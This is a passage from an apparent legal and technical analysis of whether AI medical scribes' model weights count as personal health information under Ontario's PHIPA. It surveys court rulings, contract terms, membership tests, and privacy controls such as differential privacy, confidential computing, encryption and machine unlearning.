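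The EDPB opinion and the Hamburg paper also disagree about whether unlawful training affects later users of a model. The Hamburg paper says it never does. The EDPB opinion agrees only if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, it says a clinic should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully before deploying another company's model, and check more thoroughly where the risks are higher.

The opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind courts, but it now has little official opposition. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a German law professor's submission to the federal regulator, reports that Hamburg's authority explicitly gave up its opposing view at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. She cites two independent sources.

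Pesch considers it nearly certain that someone can identify people from the large public models. For a fine-tuned model, she would focus on whether the model can output its fine-tuning data, and she accepts that the risk may be low. Her example is a transcription feature in a messaging app, which is far less likely to output training data than a public model that researchers constantly attack. An AI scribe resembles the messaging feature. She thinks developers must still support claims of low risk with evidence.

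### What copyright judges have decided

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model's weights contain copies of the works a developer trained it on. In November 2025 a Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. The court treated the models' memorization of the lyrics as copying.

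The Munich court did so again in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno. Suno lost on most points, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song. Both rulings are first-instance decisions.

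London's High Court reached the opposite result in November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted that an intangible electronic item could be an infringing "article" (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*), but held that it had to be or contain a copy. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The judge considered it irrelevant that the developer had copied the images to train on them.

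Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

These cases are only a loose guide to PHIPA. They conflict partly because the facts differed. The Munich judges had evidence that the models reproduced original works, while the London judge found that the weights stored none. Copyright also protects the form of a work, whereas PHIPA protects facts about people, so a model can disclose a patient's HIV status in new words without copying anything, or copy a clinic's standard list of absent symptoms without identifying anybody.

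The MP3 comparison helps rebut the argument that a lossy, encoded version of a record contains no information, because a clinic that kept its dictated notes as MP3 files would still have those notes.

### When the vendor's contract ends

| Event | If nobody could foreseeably get patients' details out of the weights | If someone could |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor keeps the model | The Act permits it, though the contract may not | The vendor has no authority to retain the information |
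| The vendor deletes the transcripts | Ordinary secure deletion is enough | The deletion may not be secure while the weights exist |
| A patient asks for access | She can't get the weights | She probably still can't, because they may not be a record |
| A thief copies the weights | No duty to notify patients | The clinic must notify patients, and the commissioner |

An agent may retain information only if its duties require it, and a former vendor has no duties to the clinic. If the weights contain personal health information, the vendor has to return or destroy them. It could in principle return a model it fine-tuned for one clinic, and the regulation doesn't treat giving information back to its source as a disclosure. But if the fine-tuning produced only a small add-on file, the clinic can't use it without the model it modifies, and the provider of a commercial model won't hand that over.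 Destruction is therefore usually the only practical choice. A vendor can't return a shared model to one clinic, because that would disclose other clinics' patient information.

A vendor that keeps a shared model also uses it, and the Act defines "use" broadly. If the weights contain information about the first clinic's patients, the vendor arguably uses that information each time the model drafts a note for another clinic. On the narrower view that weights fall outside the Act, the vendor breaches it only when a patient's details appear in an output.

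The woman with the cough can ask the clinic for her recording, transcript and note, and for any log of them that the clinic controls. She probably can't ask for the weights, or require someone to query the model about her, because the right of access applies to records. Section 13(2) requires the custodian to keep information a patient has requested until she has exhausted her remedies under the Act, so the vendor should ask the clinic about open requests before it erases anything.

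The duty to report theft applies to information, so it could cover a stolen model if the model counts as patient information. A vendor that is still the clinic's agent must tell the clinic, which must notify the patients. The Government of Ontario's regulation also requires the clinic to notify the commissioner of a theft, or of unauthorized use by someone who should have known it was unauthorized. This could apply to a vendor that knowingly kept running a model that leaks patient information after the vendor's authority ended.

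It may be difficult to work out whom to notify. If the vendor has deleted the training files, it may no longer know whose visits it used, and keeping a list would require it to retain patient information. It would be better for the clinic to keep the list, since it already has the patients' charts.

A contract can settle much of this more cheaply than a lawsuit. If a clause only requires the vendor to delete "all data", the vendor could argue that weights aren't data. The clause should also name fine-tuned weights, add-on files and their backups, and apply whether or not they count as personal health information.

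### The test result that would decide the question

Both arguments about the Act depend on whether the model reveals measurably more about the patients it trained on than about similar patients who weren't in its training data. The clearest evidence that the Act covers the weights would be a model that gives real health facts about training patients much more often than about the matched patients. The prompts should contain only what someone such as a spouse, an employer or a former clinic employee might plausibly know. A model that reproduces a random label planted in its training data would be weaker evidence, because the label isn't a fact about anyone's health.

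A model may count as personal health information if a membership test can show that a particular patient's record was used to train it. Under PHIPA, information that relates to providing care to a person is personal health information, and the test result could reveal that someone was a patient at a participating clinic. The Hamburg paper treats membership tests as irrelevant to what a model stores, while the EDPB lists them among the attacks a developer should test. Researchers have reported weak average results for some medical models, which wouldn't reliably identify anyone, but a near-certain result for one patient could.

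A favourable result needs more support. The testers should have direct access to the weights as well as to the scribe's interface, and should first show that their attack works on a model that has clearly memorized its records. They also need to test enough people. If an attack succeeds on none of *n* randomly chosen training patients, the true success rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about

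3/*n*

If an attack fails on all 3,000 patients tested, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean up to 200 exposed people in a model trained on 200,000 patients. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for any person, so a low average isn't enough in Europe. PHIPA's definition of identifying information refers to "an individual", which suggests the same approach, but PHIPA sets no numerical threshold.

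The testers need the training records and a group of comparable people whose records were not used in training. A vendor that deletes the training records before the test, as its contract probably requires, destroys evidence that could clear its model. The vendor should run the test while it is still the clinic's agent, with the clinic's permission, and give the clinic the results before deleting anything.

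## Technical controls on retention and training, and how they perform in tests

Technical controls can limit what a vendor is able to do with a transcript, in addition to the limits set by contract. They can keep the transcript from the vendor, make it unreadable, or reduce what a model retains from it. Some of these controls work well and have few drawbacks. Others make the model much worse or fail when researchers attack them.

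### Running the model in the clinic

A clinic can avoid the model provider by running a downloadable (open-weight) model on its own machines. The audio, transcript and draft then stay on those machines.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. The research organization Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

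Few clinics could run those models, though. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each its weights would take up roughly 550 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card holds 24. Smaller models fit on such a card and can be good enough for narrow jobs. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned to pick out items from radiology reports did as well as a leading hosted model, and training it took at most about 20 gigabytes of memory.

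Writing a whole note is harder. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) found that a self-hosted, fine-tuned Mistral model omitted and invented more information than the commercial systems did. The study was constrained by limited hardware, and small models have improved since, so the result is probably too pessimistic for a clinic choosing a model now.

Cost is the other difficulty. *CardioLM* (2026) notes that European hospitals often have to process patient data on their own systems, which can require specialized graphics processors and considerable engineering work. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) warns that the demands may be prohibitive for places such as dental schools. A two-doctor practice faces much the same problem.

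If a clinic can manage it, local deployment removes most of the legal difficulty with the first three practices. No outside party receives the transcript, so none needs to be an agent to draft the note. The clinic keeps its own logs for its own purposes, and it can fine-tune on its own notes if PHIPA permits that use. Pooled training can't happen unless the clinic exports something. Leaks remain possible, and *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) notes that such a system still depends on open-source components, model-loading code and networked support services. A vendor's technician who logs in remotely to fix the software would also be handling patient information and would need a legal role to do so.

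### A separate layer for each customer

When fine-tuning for one clinic produces a small add-on file, or layer, the method is usually LoRA. It leaves each large grid of weights *W* as it was and trains two thin grids, *A* and *B*, whose product the software adds to it:

adjusted *W* = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a thickness of 4, *A* and *B* together contain 16,384 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The vendor can keep one copy of the base model for all its customers and load the right clinic's layer with each request.

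This suits the third practice well. What the model learned from the clinic's records is in one small file, so the vendor can delete that file when the contract ends, and the base model has learned nothing from the clinic. If one patient withdraws, the vendor can retrain the layer without that patient's notes. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025), training a layer for a one-billion-parameter model on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries took only about three hours. But the vendor has to keep the other training records to retrain the layer, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete transcripts.

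A separate layer for each customer keeps customers' data apart, but the layer can still memorize what it was trained on. Dufour and Duncan's membership test distinguished training notes from other notes with an AUC of 0.565, against about 0.5 for models with stronger protection. Szep and colleagues also extracted names from layers of this kind, in models trained on German discharge letters. Making the layer eight times thicker increased the variety of names the model completed, but not the number. If the layer serves only the clinic whose records it was trained on, a leak mostly exposes patients to staff who can already open their charts, though many of those staff have no reason to open a particular one.

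### Sealed hardware

A cloud company's administrators can normally read whatever a program on its machines is processing. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the program's memory with keys the company never has. The graphics processors and the links between them are protected the same way, so the company cannot read the prompt, the draft or the model's weights even while the model is running.

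The customer also gets evidence that the right program is running, through a process called remote attestation. When the sealed machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's software sends the transcript only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not what the program does. A program that writes every transcript to an outside log will still have a matching fingerprint. Someone therefore has to read the source code to confirm that it keeps nothing, and check that this code produces that fingerprint. A model provider that insists on a 30-day safety log could build one into the sealed program, and a careful reader of the code would find it.

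| Study | Hardware | Cost of sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% less text per second |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | Nvidia H100 | 21–30% longer waits |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with stock software, 10–13% for training |

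Asad and Grunseid explain much of the difference between tuned and stock software. Sealing adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the main processor sends to the graphics processor. Their test program sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and sealing made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they compared sealed and unsealed runs on the same machine. The check itself seems to add little delay, as *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation system added no measurable delay beyond that of the sealed machine.

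Even the worst of these figures would be tolerable for a scribe, since a ten-second draft would take about fourteen seconds. Asad and Grunseid explicitly did not study whether the seal holds against a determined attacker.

Sealed hardware is most useful for the first practice, because it can let a customer check that nothing is kept instead of relying on a promise. It may also help with the model provider's legal role, because a clinic could argue that it has disclosed nothing to a company that can't read what it receives. No Ontario decision seems to have tested this argument, and American regulators don't accept a similar one for cloud hosts. The argument doesn't cover the scribe vendor if its own servers handle the readable transcript before and after the sealed step.

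### Hiding identifiers before the text leaves

A clinic can also hide the sensitive parts of the text before sending it. Plain redaction deletes or masks them, which may leave the model without information it needs. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests HERALD, a June 2026 method that encrypts the sensitive parts instead.

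HERALD runs on the clinic's side. One program finds medical terms, names and numbers, and a set of grammar rules finds other important nouns. The software reduces each word to its base form, so that "tumors" becomes "tumor", and replaces it with a code that depends on a secret key. Markers show the model where each code starts and ends. The same word always gets the same code, so a model trained on such text can learn how a code is used without learning what it stands for. The clinic keeps the key and uses it to decode the model's answer.

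The researchers fine-tuned several models on medical exam questions and compared the best results:

| What the model saw | Best accuracy on MedMCQA |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.5% |
| Sensitive words in the question encrypted | 68.3% |
| Sensitive words in the question and the answer options encrypted | 57.7% |
| The whole question encrypted, options readable | 53.8% |
| Everything encrypted | 39.4% |

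A random guess would be right 25% of the time. On a harder American exam, the best accuracy fell from 57.0% to 49.7% when the model could read the options but not the sensitive words in the question. Training took 30% longer because the codes are longer than the words they replace, and the typical answer took 15% longer.

The 68.3% figure calls for caution because it depends on readable answer options, which a doctor's visit doesn't have. An AI scribe has to write out the diagnosis and the dose itself, so the third row may be a closer comparison, although copying a code into a note is easier than reasoning about it. The study didn't include real patient conversations or note-writing. All the models in the table had also been trained on encrypted text, which an off-the-shelf hosted model would not have been.

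Sheth and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the protection. The surrounding words stay readable, so if only the name of the disease is hidden in a sentence about a positive HIV test, a reader can still guess a good deal. Because a word always gets the same code, someone with many notes could count how often each code occurs and match the most frequent codes to common conditions. Anyone who steals the key can read everything. To use this software with an AI scribe, a clinic would also need speech recognition on its own machines, because the software can encrypt only text.

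Encrypting data before sending it makes the first two practices much safer, because any logs at the model provider contain codes in place of names and diagnoses. It also reduces the harm from the third and fourth, because any codes the model memorizes are unreadable. But these protections don't apply to a vendor that holds the key, as it might if it built the clinic's app.

### Removing duplicates

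Developers often delete repeated passages before training, which takes little computation and shortens training. In patient records, the obvious passages to delete are those that doctors paste from one note into the next.

Removing duplicates has an uncertain benefit on health data. The evidence on repetition is mixed, and none of the memorization experiments on patient records compared models trained with and without duplicates. A model can also memorize text it has seen only once, so removing duplicates doesn't protect a patient with a single unusual visit. It is sensible preparation for the third and fourth practices, but doesn't change the legal position in either.

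### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these controls that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them also contains a particular unit, such as one note. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*

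Here exp(*ε*) is 2.718… raised to the power *ε*. If *ε* is small, the training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model without the note, so nobody can learn much about the note from the model. Engineers call *ε* the privacy budget. *δ* is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000.

The usual method changes the training step. The software calculates how each example would shift the weights and shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds the shifts together, adds random noise and updates the weights. The size limit keeps any one example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect it still has.

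The definition limits how well anyone can tell whether a note was in the training data. Suppose an attacker wrongly accuses 1% of the notes that weren't there. The share of training notes the attacker correctly identifies can be at most

exp(*ε*) × 1% + *δ*

With *ε* = 1, the formula caps the share of notes that can be identified at 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, which is barely better than guessing at random. With *ε* = 8, the cap is 2,981 × 1%, or 2,981%, which is no useful limit because nobody can identify more than 100% of the notes.

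Dufour and Duncan measured how much such budgets reduce a model's performance. Their models assigned diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes that the model found.

| Budget *ε* | Most training notes an attacker can identify, at 1% false alarms | Best coding score |
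|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.29 |
| 6 | No useful cap | 0.33 |
| No protection | No cap | 0.52 |

A privacy budget strict enough to give a meaningful guarantee halved the score. The best method at the two looser budgets also took 38 to 49 hours to train, compared with three hours without protection. The researchers' own attack did no better than chance at any budget, including *ε* = 6, where the formula gives no meaningful guarantee. That is mildly reassuring, but the attack also did poorly against the unprotected model, so it may have been too weak to find much.

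The researchers also tried a method close to what privacy regulators recommend. They trained a text generator with differential privacy, used it to write synthetic discharge summaries, and trained the final model on those summaries. The score stayed at about 0.22 however large the privacy budget was, because the synthetic summaries had lost too much clinical content.

Szep and colleagues in Munich got better results with differential privacy. With a privacy budget of 6, their small model wrote follow-up plans almost as well as it did without protection, scoring 0.70 rather than 0.72 for similarity to the real plans. When the researchers supplied a name's first letter, the protected model completed an average of about 27 names, down from 46, which they describe as a reduction of only about 40%. But the same model had completed 25 names before fine-tuning, so differential privacy removed nearly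 all of the increase that fine-tuning seems to have caused. It had no visible effect on a model eight times larger, which completed 50 names with protection and 48 without, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

The loss of accuracy is much larger with a small dataset. On 2,553 pathology reports, the same budget cut the model's accuracy score for information extraction from 0.86 to 0.55. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that the method depends on very large batches, which are the groups of examples the software combines before each adjustment. The noise matters less when more examples share it. A clinic with 25 visits a day produces only about 6,000 transcripts a year, so differential privacy is hard to use for the third practice. It works best for the fourth, where a vendor pools hundreds of clinics' records, but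 that practice is the least compatible with the agent's role.

### Why the protected unit must be the patient

The guarantee covers whatever unit the developer chose, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a small *ε* for an irrelevant unit. Google's VaultGemma, a general language model, protects stretches of 1,024 tokens. A twelve-minute conversation is roughly 2,400 tokens, so that unit wouldn't cover a whole visit. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* uses one document as the unit, which makes sense when each document is about a different person. Dufour and Duncan protected one discharge summary at a time.

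Patients have more than one note. If each note has a budget of *ε* and a patient has *k* notes, the guarantee for the patient weakens to a budget of about

*k* × *ε*

Under the strict budget of *ε* = 1 per note, the attacker's cap is 2.7% for a patient with one note and 7.4% for a patient with two. With five notes it is 148%, which no longer limits the attacker. Patients in the American family-practice study had an average of 14 notes each. A per-note guarantee gives the least protection to people with chronic illnesses, who have the most notes and tend to have the most to lose from a leak.

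To protect patients, the training software has to limit the combined effect of all of one patient's notes. Grouping those notes requires a patient number or code on every record, which conflicts with de-identification methods that deliberately break the links between a patient's records. Szep and colleagues couldn't test protection per patient because their data didn't show which letters concerned the same person.

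Retraining on the same records also adds to the total *ε*. A vendor that trains a new version every month, at *ε* = 1 each time, can reach a total of 12 by the end of the year. A clinic given a figure for *ε* should ask what unit it covers and whether it includes every training run.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods reverse the training step, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on those records, while a second term in the calculation protects its performance on everything else. If this worked, a vendor could keep a shared model after a clinic left, or honour a patient's withdrawal.

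Unlearning has mostly failed on medical data. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,820 patient notes from published case reports, and then on questions and answers about them. It applied four unlearning methods to random groups of patients. Two barely changed the model's knowledge, even of the patients it was supposed to forget. A third made the model forget them, but only by reducing it to repeating the same word. The fourth did well until the group reached 20% of the patients, and then it collapsed too. Forgetting patients who shared a disease also damaged what the model knew about other people with that disease. The paper warns that a model may stop answering the original question about a patient but still answer a different one.

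Records that a model seems to have forgotten are often recoverable. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with Canadian postal codes, social insurance numbers, birth years and blood types, had a model memorize them, and used five methods to make it forget some. After one of these methods, the model answered questions about postal codes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postal codes by picking the letter or digit the model considered least likely at each position. This worked because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

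That attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so a receptionist using the scribe couldn't carry it out, but the vendor's engineers could. Other findings point the same way:

- *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that simple methods can still read forgotten data from a model's internal workings.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten content back, which is worrying for a vendor that updates its model regularly.
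- Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, worked out which people or things a model had forgotten, with 100% accuracy, just by sending it questions. A patient who asked for deletion could become easier to pick out because of the request.

Some evidence suggests that information removed from a model can stay removed. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed several topics from a model and then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 training steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other topics. Those questions covered general facts, and the same test hasn't been run on patient records.

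Some developers train a model to withhold names rather than forget them. This was the most effective method in Szep and colleagues' test of the larger model, which completed 3 names afterwards. The untuned model had completed 83, so the training evidently suppressed ordinary guessing as well. Withholding names is useful for a scribe that clinic staff can query, but the names may still be in the weights.

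Unlearning therefore doesn't reliably make the fourth practice reversible. A vendor that keeps a shared model after "unlearning" a clinic's records would have trouble showing that nobody could foreseeably reconstruct them, especially since a published attack does this with postal codes. Deleting a clinic's separate layer or retraining the model without the records is much easier to defend.

### Who can check, and what the contract still has to do

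| Control | Who can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | The clinic, by watching or blocking outgoing traffic | Remote support sessions |
| Separate layer | The vendor, or the platform that stores the layer | Copies of the layer or the training file |
| Sealed hardware | Anyone with the attestation and a trusted fingerprint | What happens to the text outside the sealed machine |
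| Encryption before sending | The clinic, by reading what it sends | Clues in the readable words |
| Removing duplicates | Whoever holds the training files | Reworded copies |
| Differential privacy | Someone who can inspect the training program and the data | A unit smaller than the patient |
| Unlearning | Someone with the weights and a list of what should be gone | Better attacks |

Clinics can directly check only the controls that run on their own systems. To check the rest, they need an outside expert to whom the vendor gives access, and vendors guard their weights and training programs closely. Hu and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't confirm that anything has been removed. For the planted-label test of memorization, Stibbe and colleagues caution that a result from a labelled model doesn't directly establish how much the original model memorized.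 A vendor could avoid this problem by selling the labelled model.

Unlike a contract, the strongest controls work even if the vendor is dishonest or careless. A vendor that never receives the transcript can't train on it after a change of ownership, or cause it to be retained by forgetting to renew a zero-retention approval. With attestation, a failed check can reveal some breaches on the day they happen that a clinic would otherwise never have noticed. But contracts cover things controls can't, such as who pays when something goes wrong, whether the vendor may move to a different model, and what it does with a doctor's corrections.

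Contracts and technical controls do not create a lawful purpose for using health records. A vendor could pool records from 400 clinics on sealed hardware, train with a strict privacy budget for each patient, and sell the resulting scribe. Even if no employee read a transcript and the model revealed almost nothing about any patient, the vendor would still have used identifiable records to build its own product, so the controls would not make it the clinics' agent for the training.

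Under the statute's current wording, the amount of noise added during training doesn't affect whose purposes the training serves. The vendor might argue that the law should be based on harm, and that its method does less harm than a clinic that is careless with its paper records. That is a serious argument for changing the statute.

Better controls may make the clinic's duties stricter, because section 30 of PHIPA lets it use patient information only when other information would not serve the purpose. As long as encrypting the sensitive words lowers a model's exam score by eight points, a clinic can reasonably say that its scribe needs the unencrypted words. If a later method avoids that loss, the clinic will find it harder to justify sending a patient's name and diagnosis to a model provider, whatever the provider promises to do with them.
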